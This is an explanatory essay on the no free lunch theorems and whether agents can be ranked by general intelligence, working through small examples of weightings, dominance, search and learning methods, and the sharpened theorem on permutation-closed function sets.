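# No free lunch theorems and whether agents can be ranked by general intelligence

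## What it takes to rank agents by intelligence

Ranking agents by general intelligence means putting people, animals and machines in a single order according to how well they cope with many different kinds of problems. People assume such an order exists when they say that a human is smarter than a dog and a dog is smarter than a fly. Researchers disagree about whether it does. A chess program can beat every human at chess and be useless at everything else, so there may be no way to say whether the program or a human is more intelligent, beyond listing what each does better.

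Doubts about ranking agents by general intelligence come partly from the no free lunch theorems and partly from observations of actual minds. The theorems show that all methods of learning or search perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 as often expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), coauthored by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is itself specialized, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind denies.

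Behind all this lies a rather mundane problem, which is how to add up results from different tasks.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The theory's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent is a rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far (many authors call it a policy). An environment is a rule that produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. These definitions don't specify what goes on inside the agent, so Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, can count "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard" as one.

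Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average, and an agent that always guesses two earns 25. If the coins are loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten, the ranking reverses, because the agent that always guesses two now averages 81 cents a round and the agent that always guesses one averages 18.

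A test of general intelligence has to cover many environments, because an agent can score well in a single environment without being intelligent. Suppose an agent does well in an environment without randomness. As Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a second agent could ignore everything it observes, replay the first agent's moves from a list, and get exactly the same score. Nobody would call the second agent intelligent. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

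Even within one environment, someone has to decide what counts as doing well. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much late rewards count relative to early ones. Legg and Hutter deal with this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which in effect builds the preference about timing into each environment. Each agent then has a single score in each environment, its expected total reward.

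### Three agents, two environments

Those numbers fit in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each environment. A very small one is enough to show the difficulty:

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A and B each do better than C in both columns. One agent *dominates* another when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is ahead by 0.6 in the first environment and B is ahead by 0.6 in the second.

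An agent is *Pareto optimal* when no other agent dominates it, the definition Leike and Hutter (2015) give in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Here A and B are Pareto optimal and C is not. This is a weak requirement, since an agent that does terribly in 99 environments is still Pareto optimal if it outperforms every other agent in the hundredth.

Dominance gives a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable, in this case A and B. A *total ordering* is a ranking in which any two agents can be compared, ties allowed. In either kind, if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X must rank above Z. Rock, paper, scissors breaks this rule, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Alexander points out that many practical methods for comparing agents also break it.

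The claim that intelligence is a single scale, with a place on it for every possible agent, requires a total ordering. The claim that a particular AI is more intelligent than humans requires only that this one pair be comparable. A partial ordering could allow that comparison if the AI did at least as well as humans at everything.

### Where neither agent dominates, the weights decide

The obvious way to compare A with B is to average their scores, and an average needs a *weighting*: numbers saying how much each environment counts. Let the first environment have weight *w* and the second the rest, 1 − *w*. Then

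- A's average is 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*),
- B's average is 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*),

and A's lead over B is 0.6*w* − 0.6(1 − *w*), or 1.2*w* − 0.6. That is positive exactly when *w* is greater than one half. At *w* = 0.7 the scores are 0.69 for A and 0.45 for B. At *w* = 0.3 they are 0.41 and 0.65. With equal weights the two tie at 0.55. C comes last every time.

The same holds for tables of any size. If one agent dominates another, it ranks higher under every weighting that gives each environment some weight. If neither dominates, each scores higher than the other in some environment, and giving that environment enough weight ranks that agent higher overall. The ranking then depends on the choice of weights as well as the scores.

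The weights can be read as probabilities or as measures of importance. As probabilities, they give how likely the agent is to meet each environment, and the weighting is often called a prior. As measures of importance, they reflect what someone cares about, as when an employer values arithmetic more than spelling. A ranking can be more objective if the weights are probabilities, because probabilities can be wrong about the world, whereas two employers with different needs can both be right to use different weights.

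The choice of units can also act as a weighting. Suppose the second environment gave twice the score for the same play, so that A scored 0.4 there and B scored 1.6. A would then need more than two thirds of the weight on the first environment to rank above B, even though neither agent had changed. Rescaling doesn't affect dominance, which only compares scores within the same environment.

Psychologists who test humans also have to decide how to weight performance in different areas. Legg and Hutter call this question "fundamental" and raise it first about human tests, since different cultures emphasize different abilities. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, wanted each person to get a profile of scores in the various areas as well as an overall IQ. Such a profile is a row of the table, with the scores left separate. It requires no choice of weights, but it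 doesn't rank two people when each scores higher than the other in some areas.

Even so, not every ranking is arbitrary. A third player could join the coin game, guess one for ten rounds, and then switch to two for good if at least 14 of the 20 coins so far have landed heads. Over 100 rounds, this adaptable player averages about 49 cents a round with the fair coins and 75 with the loaded ones. The player who always guesses one averages 50 and 18, and the player who always guesses two averages 25 and 81. The adaptable player dominates neither of them, because it loses a little by having to learn, while each of the others happens to be right from the start in one environment. But it has the best weighted average whenever the fair coins get between about 21 and 98 percent of the weight, so people could disagree widely about the weights and still agree on which player ranks first.

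Hutter similarly remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Dominance doesn't account for such trade-offs, which is one reason to weight environments.

The other reason is that dominance gets rarer as more environments are added to the table. If a third environment rewards whatever C does with 1.0 and whatever A and B do with 0, neither A nor B dominates C any longer. With equal weights, C even comes first, with 0.43 against 0.37 for each of the others. The new environment may seem too silly to deserve much weight, but the definition of dominance ignores weights. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates any other over all the environments that a computer program could run. So a partial ordering by dominance is informative only over a limited set of environments, and choosing that set is itself a crude weighting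 that gives zero to everything outside it.

A more radical objection is that nobody should fill in the table at all. According to *Extended Intelligence* (2022), an agent and its context jointly determine which behaviors are possible, so any measure of intelligence is relative to both. On this view, there is no "general task" on which to test everyone. If that is right, even the comparison of A with C fails, because two numbers in the same column don't measure the same thing. This is plausible for some pairs, such as a bat and a human in a dark cave, who hardly face the same problem. But it seems too strong for two players who get the same coins, choice of guesses and payouts.

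### The bets inside the agent

So far, whoever ranks the agents has chosen the weights. But an agent that learns has something very like a weighting of its own. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the term *inductive bias* for the assumptions about the data that any learner needs to generalize beyond it. These assumptions make a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well.

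Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 the way hours wrap around on a clock. An unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. One rule that fits these observations leaves every number alone, so it turns 0 into 0. Another takes *x* and adds (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), which is zero at 4, 8 and 11, and it turns 0 into 9. Almost everyone prefers the first rule, but that preference doesn't come from the three observations. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, without it the two rules are equally plausible. A learner that favors the first rule does well if that rule is true and badly if the second is, and the reverse holds for a learner that favors the second.

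This is the same table as before, with A and B as the two learners and the two possible rules as the columns. A learner's inductive bias is in effect an assumption about which columns it will meet, and the learner will tend to rank high when the person ranking gives those columns the most weight. The adaptable coin player also assumes something, namely that the coins will keep behaving as they did in the first ten rounds, and would do poorly if somebody swapped them in round eleven.

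In 1739 David Hume questioned what could justify such bets. He returned to the problem in 1748, asking why people should expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them just because bread has done so in the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, logic alone can't supply the reason, because nature could change its course without contradiction, and an appeal to past experience assumes the uniformity of nature that it is supposed to establish.

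### Ways to choose the weights, or do without them

Researchers have proposed several ways to rank agents. One is to average performance over all possible problems with equal weight. This assumes that patternless worlds are as likely as orderly ones, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think "seems absurd" for any real situation. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. Alexander uses an election in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of the margin. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues), so a high score counts for less if it took more prior knowledge or practice. Psychologists use statistics to find out whether people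 who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and whether a single dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for much of that pattern.

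## Averaging over every possible problem makes all methods equal

All agents tie when every possible problem gets the same weight, which seems like the neutral choice because it favors no problem. Wolpert and Macready proved this for search methods in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), and similar theorems cover systems that learn from examples and agents that act. The result is still technically a total ordering, but every agent has the same rank.

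Strauss and Balasubramanian's *No Free Lunch* traces the various theorems to "the same basic insight". One way to put it is that if every problem counts equally, what an agent has observed is no guide to what it hasn't observed.

### Search

Wolpert and Macready consider a finite set X of points, a finite set Y of values, and an unknown function *f* that gives each point a value. A search method checks the values of points one at a time to find a good one. It can use everything it has found so far to choose the next point, as long as it never visits a point twice. Wolpert and Macready judge the method by the values it has found after checking *m* points. The measure could be the best value so far, for example, or the number of points it checked to reach some target.

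Igel, in *No Free Lunch Theorems*, uses a case small enough to write out in full. There are four points, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each has the value 0 or 1, which makes 2^4 = 16 possible functions:

| Function | Value at 00 | Value at 01 | Value at 10 | Value at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
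| f5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f14 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two methods get two looks each. The fixed method always looks at 00 and then at 01. The adaptive method starts at 11, and then goes to 10 if it found a 1 there and to 00 if it found a 0. Sorting the functions by the values each method finds, in order, gives this:

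| Values found | Fixed method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | f0, f4, f8, f12 | f0, f2, f4, f6 |
| 0, then 1 | f2, f6, f10, f14 | f1, f3, f5, f7 |
| 1, then 0 | f1, f5, f9, f13 | f8, f9, f10, f11 |
| 1, then 1 | f3, f7, f11, f15 | f12, f13, f14, f15 |

Every cell contains exactly four functions, so if the goal is to find at least one 1, each method fails on four functions and succeeds on twelve. They don't fail on the same four, though. The fixed method succeeds on f2 and f6, where the adaptive method fails, and the reverse is true for f8 and f12.

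Wolpert and Macready's theorem is that this always happens. For any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of looks *m* and any sequence of values *s*,

Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*. P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that method *a* finds exactly the values *s* in its first *m* looks at *f*. For a method that doesn't use randomness this probability is 0 or 1, so the sum just counts functions, as the table does. The proof goes one look at a time:

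1. Before its first look a method has no information, so it starts at the same point whatever the function is. Each value at that point belongs to the same number of functions, |Y|^(|X| − 1), because the values at all the other points can still be anything. In the example that is 2^3 = 8.
2. Now take only the functions that have some particular value at the first point. The method can't yet tell them apart, so it goes to the same second point for all of them. Among these functions, too, each value at the second point is equally common, with |Y|^(|X| − 2) functions for each. In the example that is 4.
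3. Every further look divides the remaining functions equally in the same way. After *m* looks, each sequence of values belongs to |Y|^(|X| − *m*) functions.

That number doesn't depend on the method. A clever choice of points changes which functions fall in each cell of the table, but not how many.

The same argument works with dice. Picking a function at random, with all functions equally likely, is like rolling a fair die for each point to decide its value. The odds don't change if each die is rolled only when the method looks at its point. The method is then choosing which unrolled die to roll next, and no choice is better than another. This also holds for methods that make random choices because, as Igel explains, each is equivalent to picking a deterministic method at random.

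The theorem also determines how long a search takes on average. Igel gives the average number of looks needed to find one of *n* targets among |X| points as (|X| + 1)/(*n* + 1). With one target among four points, that is 2.5. The functions with a single 1 are f1, f2, f4 and f8, and the fixed method, if it continues through the points in order, finds the 1 on its first, second, third and fourth look. All methods tie on these four functions alone, because relabelling the points only turns one of the four into another (the set is closed under permutation). The formula holds because, in whatever order a method visits the points, the *n* targets divide the other |X| − *n* points into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the method has to get through one stretch before it reaches a target. With one target among a million points, every method takes 500,000.5 looks on average.

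The theorem implies that hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighboring point, does no better on average than hill descending, which keeps moving to the worst, even when the goal is to find a high value. Hill climbing often works in practice because neighboring points tend to have similar values, but in most of the functions the theorem covers, they don't. Any method that beats random search on some functions must also do worse than random search on the others, taken together. And no method can match another on every function and beat it on some, since its average would then be higher. Wolpert and Macready therefore warn against generalizing from a few test problems, and their warning also applies to ranking agents by benchmarks.

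Two methods with equal averages can still differ in how far each falls behind the other on a single function. Suppose the score is the number of 1s found in two looks. On f12 the adaptive method finds two and the fixed method finds none, but the fixed method never leads by two. It leads by one on five functions (f2, f3, f6, f7 and f11), while the adaptive method leads by one on three (f8, f13 and f14), so the totals are equal. Wolpert and Macready call this a "head-to-head minimax" distinction and give their own example with three points and three values. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind a rival could prefer the adaptive method without any opinion about which functions are likely. This is a rather weak basis for a ranking, though, and Wolpert and Macready didn't know how common such differences are.

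### Learning from examples

Unlike a search method, which chooses where to look, a supervised learner gets a fixed set of examples, the training set, and has to predict the values at other points. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) traces the learning versions of the theorems back to work that Wolpert began publishing in 1992 and to a 1994 paper by Schaffer, who called the result a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert and Schaffer both measure *off-training-set error*, the error rate on points outside the training set.

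The proof uses the same count as before. If a learner has seen *m* points, |Y|^(|X| − *m*) functions fit them, and at any new point equally many of those functions give each possible value. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to their puzzle about the numbers from 0 to 18, in which the unknown rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. These three observations fit 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion, turn 0 into 0, but just as many turn it into 9, and just as many turn it into 7. A learner that guesses 0 for the input 0 is right for one rule in 19, and so is a learner that answers 7 to everything.

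In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting. Each way of predicting makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Over all histories, a person who expects each day to be like the one before therefore makes each number of mistakes equally often as a person who expects the opposite. Hedging doesn't lower the average error either. If a forecast is a probability and its error is the distance from what happens, a cautious forecaster has fewer excellent and fewer terrible histories but the same average error of one half.

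In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) applied the theorem to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The user holds back some of the examples, trains each candidate method on the rest, and picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the held-back examples. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate that makes the most errors. The theorem covers both procedures because each is a rule that turns examples into predictions.

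The 16 functions are enough to check this. A learner sees the values at 00, 01 and 10 and predicts the value at 11 by choosing between two candidates, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1". Cross-validation picks the value that was more common among the three examples, which is right for f0, f1, f2, f4, f11, f13, f14 and f15. Anti-cross-validation picks the less common value and is right for the other eight.

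Nobody would use anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert (2020) doesn't recommend it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* He regards out-of-sample testing as a formal version of the scientific method, in which new experiments decide between theories. Researchers argue about almost every other bias in learning, such as a preference for smooth functions or short descriptions, but nobody argues about the preference for methods that do well in out-of-sample tests. According to Wolpert, nobody has formalized the assumption that would justify this preference.

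Past experience with orderly problems doesn't justify expecting more of them if every sequence of problems is equally likely. Learning a bias from experience is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to it. Whatever problems have been solved so far, every possibility for the next one remains equally likely. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with one of the possible rules for the numbers 0 to 18, and all the rules are equally common. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures whose rule gives the right answer survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors have all been right three times, but when a new number comes on the fourth day, only 1 in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as on the first day. They do no better because the original population had no tendency toward orderly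 rules for selection to act on.

### Agents that act

Neither theorem quite covers an agent whose actions change what happens next. Hibbard (2008) proved a version for this case in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. His environments are finite-state machines in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and requires that a machine never return to a state it has been in. Every agent then has the same expected score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

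To prove this, he picks one state and one action and pairs up machines that are identical except for the reward they give for that action in that state. The agent's experience is the same with both machines until it takes that action there, so it is equally likely to reach that point in either. It can't return, so it can't use what it learns about the reward to collect it again. Every reward therefore turns up equally often over all the pairs.

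In a small example of the theorem, an agent presses left or right, gets a reward of 0 or 1, presses again, and gets a second reward of 0 or 1. The first reward depends on the first press, so two numbers describe it (one for left and one for right). The second reward depends on both presses, so describing it takes four more numbers. Each of the six numbers can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible environments.

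A sensible-looking agent might press left, then press left again if the reward was 1 and switch to right if it was 0. In 32 of the 64 environments, the first press gives a reward of 1, and in half of those the second left press also gives 1. In the other 32, the first press gives 0, and switching to right gives 1 in half of them. So the agent's total reward is 2 in 16 environments, 1 in 32 environments and 0 in 16 environments, an average of 1. Without randomness there are eight possible agents, because the first press can be left or right and so can the press that follows each reward. All eight get each total in the same number of environments. Agents that choose at random are mixtures of the eight, so they also average 1.

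The choice of buttons matters despite the tie. Somebody who could read all six numbers in advance would average about 1.59. But the agent can't read them, and the first reward gives no information about the second.

The result of the first press would be a hint about the second if each button always gave the same reward. Only four of the 64 environments work this way. Across those four, an agent that repeats a successful press and switches after a failure averages 1.25. An agent that always presses left averages 1, and one that switches after a success and repeats a failure averages 0.75. Counting only these environments gives the other 60 a weight of zero, and the agents no longer tie but rank in the order most people would expect.

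Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets his condition against repeated states, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere, though he grants that the condition may seem artificial. People still learn, even if no situation repeats exactly, because they recognize situations that resemble earlier ones. In Hibbard's evenly weighted collection of machines, recognizing similar situations doesn't help, because two states that produce similar observations are no more likely than any other two to give similar rewards. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

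### What the theorems leave out

Even with equal weights, agents tie only on the performance measures that the theorems cover, which don't include the amount of computation an agent uses. Igel points out that a method that checks the points in order therefore counts the same as one that runs a complicated simulation before checking each point. Wolpert and Macready put measures such as clock time outside the scope of their results. If agents had to act before a deadline, a slow one could lose to a fast one in every environment.

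Repeated looks don't count either, but many real search methods revisit points. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, make random changes to a solution and can easily undo earlier ones. A method that picks one of the four points at random each time, without remembering its earlier picks, needs four looks on average to find a single target, compared with 2.5 for any method that remembers. It could keep a list of visited points, but that takes up memory, which the theorems also leave out.

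In learning, the corresponding omission is test cases that were already in the training set. Suppose a learner is tested on all 19 numbers from the earlier example after seeing the answers for three. If it remembers those answers and guesses the rest, it gets about 20 percent right on average. A learner that gives wrong answers for those three and guesses the rest gets about 4 percent. So an agent with a good memory outranks a forgetful one even when all problems have equal weight. The theorems do rule out an advantage from generalizing, which is most of what people mean by intelligence.

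Off-training-set error might still make learning look harder than it is. Most of learning theory counts errors on both old and new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that if outcomes are partly random, so that the same kind of oatmeal is tasty on some days and not on others, a system can still learn something about familiar cases. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, calls off-training-set error neither "right" nor "wrong" and uses it to separate generalization from memory.

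The objection is sound for 19 numbers, but it has little force for larger problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite 2006 work by Roos and colleagues on how much the two measures differ. Suppose each case has 40 yes-or-no features and every combination is equally likely. Even with a million training examples, the two kinds of expected error differ by less than one in a million, because hardly any test case repeats a training example. In cases like this, a system has to generalize whichever way its users measure the error.

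### How learning theory is possible at all

Learning theorists have proved that certain methods work well whatever the source of the data, which seems to contradict the claim that all methods are equal. If the two kinds of error are nearly the same, the difference between them can't explain the apparent contradiction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a method that starts with a *model*, in this case a list of candidate rules, and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Assume that the examples and the test cases come independently from the same source. Then the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds the error of the best rule on the list by at most

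√(ln *M* / 2*n*),

where *M* is the number of rules and *n* the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples this comes to about 0.019. So if the best rule on the list is wrong 5 percent of the time, the method will be wrong at most about 7 percent of the time on average. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, ends up just as close to the worst rule on the list.

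Under equal weights, however, both methods should be wrong half the time when there are two possible answers. This is possible only if the best and worst rules on the list are also wrong about half the time, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that they are. Nearly all of the equally weighted functions are patternless, so a list drawn up in advance is very unlikely to contain a useful rule. The guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best rule still holds, but it doesn't help when the best rule is no better than guessing.

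Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that guarantees of this kind are relative to a model. If the list contains a good rule, the sensible method will find one nearly as good, and the opposite method won't. Similarly, with enough data, cross-validation does about as well as the best candidate method, while anti-cross-validation does about as badly as the worst. They say they can't imagine a condition under which one could prove anything interesting in favor of anti-cross-validation.

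This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation, but someone still has to choose the model. For the 19 numbers, one model contains all the straight-line rules, *ax* + *b*, including the rule that leaves every number unchanged. Ebtekar and colleagues construct another from the rules *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, including the rule that turns 0 into 9. Each model contains 361 rules. The formula above depends only on the number of rules, so it gives the same result for both models, although a learner that uses the wrong one will do badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the model leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also admit that method and model are hard to separate for neural networks, which can represent almost any function. Much of the bias in neural networks seems to come from how the training procedure chooses among the many functions that fit the data.

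Wolpert explains the apparent contradiction differently. In his 2020 chapter, he objects that the positive results fix the true function and average over the data sets it might have produced, whereas someone using a learning method knows the data set but not the function. Applying the positive results to that person's situation requires weighting the possible functions by how probable they are. This seems compatible with Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account, since choosing a model is a rough way of saying which functions to take seriously.

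### Does the equal weighting need a defense?

Their real disagreement is about what the equal weighting shows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the claim that all learning methods are equivalent depends on an assumption that nobody has justified. Treating every function as equally likely assumes that nothing can be learned, so no method learns better than another. They trace the point back at least to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, the balls already drawn don't affect what to expect from the rest.

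They replace the claim that all methods are equivalent with a weaker one that doesn't need any weighting. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This rules out a method that succeeds wherever success is possible, but it doesn't make all methods equal. They cite theorems by Belot about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. These show that, for some standards of success, every method has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in others too. By those standards, some methods are strictly better than others, but none is best.

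Wolpert answers this kind of criticism by saying that he never recommended the equal weighting as a description of the world. In his 2023 article, which responds to a book by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, he calls the theorems "a mathematical tool" and writes that whether the weighting is hostile to induction "is irrelevant". Its purpose is to show that any advantage has to come from a fit between the method and the problems that get the most weight. Wolpert and Macready call this fit alignment. They suggest that decades of research on the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have produced methods that suit the particular versions researchers care about.

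Wolpert also answers people who say that the world obviously has patterns. He compares two methods over all possible weightings of the functions and finds that if one method does better under some weightings, it must do correspondingly worse under others. Loosely speaking, as many weightings favor one method as the other. Wolpert infers that anyone who prefers a method has to name the pattern it exploits, not just say that there is one.

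Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the problem up a level, since counting all weightings equally is itself an equal weighting that needs a defense. I think they are right as far as the phrase "as many" goes.

But Wolpert's practical point doesn't depend on counting weightings. In the 16-function example, where the goal is to find a 1 in two looks, extra weight on f2 and f6 puts the fixed method ahead, and extra weight on f8 and f12 puts the adaptive method ahead. Extra weight on f0, where both methods fail, leaves them tied. All three weightings are uneven, so knowing only that the weights are uneven doesn't help in choosing between the methods.

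## Which sets and weightings of problems keep all methods equal

Search methods can remain equal even when functions have uneven weights, as in the case of f0. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out which sets of functions keep all methods equal when the functions have equal weight. Later work extended their result to uneven weights.

### Sets with every rearrangement

Relabelling the points moves a function's values around without changing them. For example, swapping the labels 00 and 01 turns f1, whose only 1 is at 00, into f2, whose only 1 is at 01. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if relabelling the points never turns a function in the set into one outside it. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search methods tie on an evenly weighted set if and only if the set is closed under permutation, a result known as the sharpened no free lunch theorem. As in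 the original theorem, the methods never visit a point twice, and a tie means equal averages on every measure that depends only on the values found.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, use the 16 functions to give examples of a closed set and one that isn't closed. The set {f1, f2, f4, f8} is closed because it contains every function with a single 1. Adding f3, which has 1s at 00 and 01, gives a set that isn't closed, because relabelling can turn f3 into f5, which has 1s at 00 and 10 and isn't in the set.

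Suppose each method can check two inputs to find a 1. On the closed set, every method succeeds on two of the four functions. With f3 added, a method that checks 00 and 01 succeeds on three of the five, while a method that checks 10 and 11 succeeds on only two. Adding the other five functions with two 1s closes the set again, and every method then succeeds on seven of the ten.

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) proves the theorem without probability, even for infinite search spaces. In the finite case, a method that visits every point never gets the same sequence of values from two different functions. The method always starts at the same point, so the first value must belong to that point. That value determines where the method goes next, which shows where the second value belongs, and so on until every value is matched to its point.

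On each of the six functions with two 1s, a method gets two 1s and two 0s in some order. There are six possible orders, and every method gets each one exactly once across the six functions. Two methods may get a given order from different functions, but both get the same six orders overall.

The theorem covers all methods and all measures at once. Two particular methods can tie on a much smaller set, which Igel, following Whitley and Rowe, calls a focus set. For example, the fixed and adaptive methods from the previous section each find one 1 in total on the pair f2 and f8, even though the pair isn't closed. So two agents can tie on a benchmark that has patterns to exploit.

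### Uneven weights

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to uneven weights, and Streeter independently proved the same result in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result* (2003). All methods tie if and only if any two functions that take each value the same number of times have the same probability. The 16 functions form five groups by their number of 1s. One function has no 1s, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. The groups can have any weights, provided the functions within each group share its weight equally. Extra weight on f0 doesn't matter because f0 is the only function in its group. But f2 shares its group with f1, f4 and f8, so extra weight on f2 alone breaks the tie.

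In an extreme case, f0, which is 0 everywhere, and f15, which is 1 everywhere, each get half the weight. A single look then reveals the whole function, but all methods still tie because no point is ever a better place to look than another. Streeter proves that all methods tie exactly when, whatever a method has seen so far, any given value is equally likely at every unseen point.

A supervised learner can do well just by learning what values to expect. With the weight on f0 and f15, a learner that sees three 1s and predicts a fourth is always right, while one that predicts a 0 is always wrong. A weighting can therefore make all search methods equal and still rank learners, so the condition for search doesn't apply to agents in general.

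Even for search, the condition is hard to believe of most real problems. Streeter imagines testing 1,000 strings from each of two families of 32-bit strings. The tested strings average 0.7 in one family and 0.3 in the other. Under the condition, the next string from the high-scoring family is no more likely to score well than the next from the low-scoring family. Anyone who expects the high-scoring family to keep doing better must therefore reject the condition. Streeter also shows that the condition generally fails when functions with shorter programs are given more weight.

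The proof that every violation separates two methods is short. Suppose f1 has probability 0.10 and f2 has probability 0.08.

1. Let method A visit the points in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, and let method B visit them in the order 01, 00, 10, 11. B finds on f2 exactly what A finds on f1, namely 1, 0, 0, 0.
2. Give a method one point if it finds exactly that sequence, and nothing otherwise.
3. A complete sequence identifies the function, so A gets the point only on f1 and B only on f2. Their averages are 0.10 and 0.08.

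The same steps work for any two functions that take each value the same number of times but have different probabilities. One method visits the points in a fixed order, and the other visits them in an order that makes the second function return the same sequence of values as the first.

The weak part of the proof is its scoring rule. With four points and a single 1, the rule rewards finding the 1 immediately, which somebody might want. With a million points, it would reward one exact sequence of a million values, which nobody would care about. Streeter concedes that the proof doesn't show that methods differ on the measures people normally use, or that any method beats random search.

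### How often the condition holds

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, calculated how many sets are closed. A closed set has to include or exclude each group as a whole. With five groups there are 2^5 = 32 ways to do this, or 31 without the empty set. The 16 functions form 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets altogether, so about 0.05 percent of them are closed. For any numbers of points |X| and values |Y|, the number of closed non-empty sets is

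2^*G* − 1, where *G* = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!)

is the number of groups. With eight points and two values, only 511 of about 10^77 sets are closed. For uneven weights, the probability that a randomly chosen weighting meets the condition is zero, since it would need some of the weights to match exactly.

The rarity of closed sets is a weaker argument against the theorem's practical relevance than it seems. Picking a set at random is itself a way of weighting problems, and a strange one, because a typical random set contains about half of all possible functions, nearly all of them patternless. Such a set is almost never closed, but it is very close to being closed. With 20 points and two possible values, 0 and 1, it contains about half a million functions, and the share of them with a 1 at any particular point typically differs from 50 percent by only about 0.05 percentage points.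 One method does choose a better first point than another, but the difference is barely noticeable.

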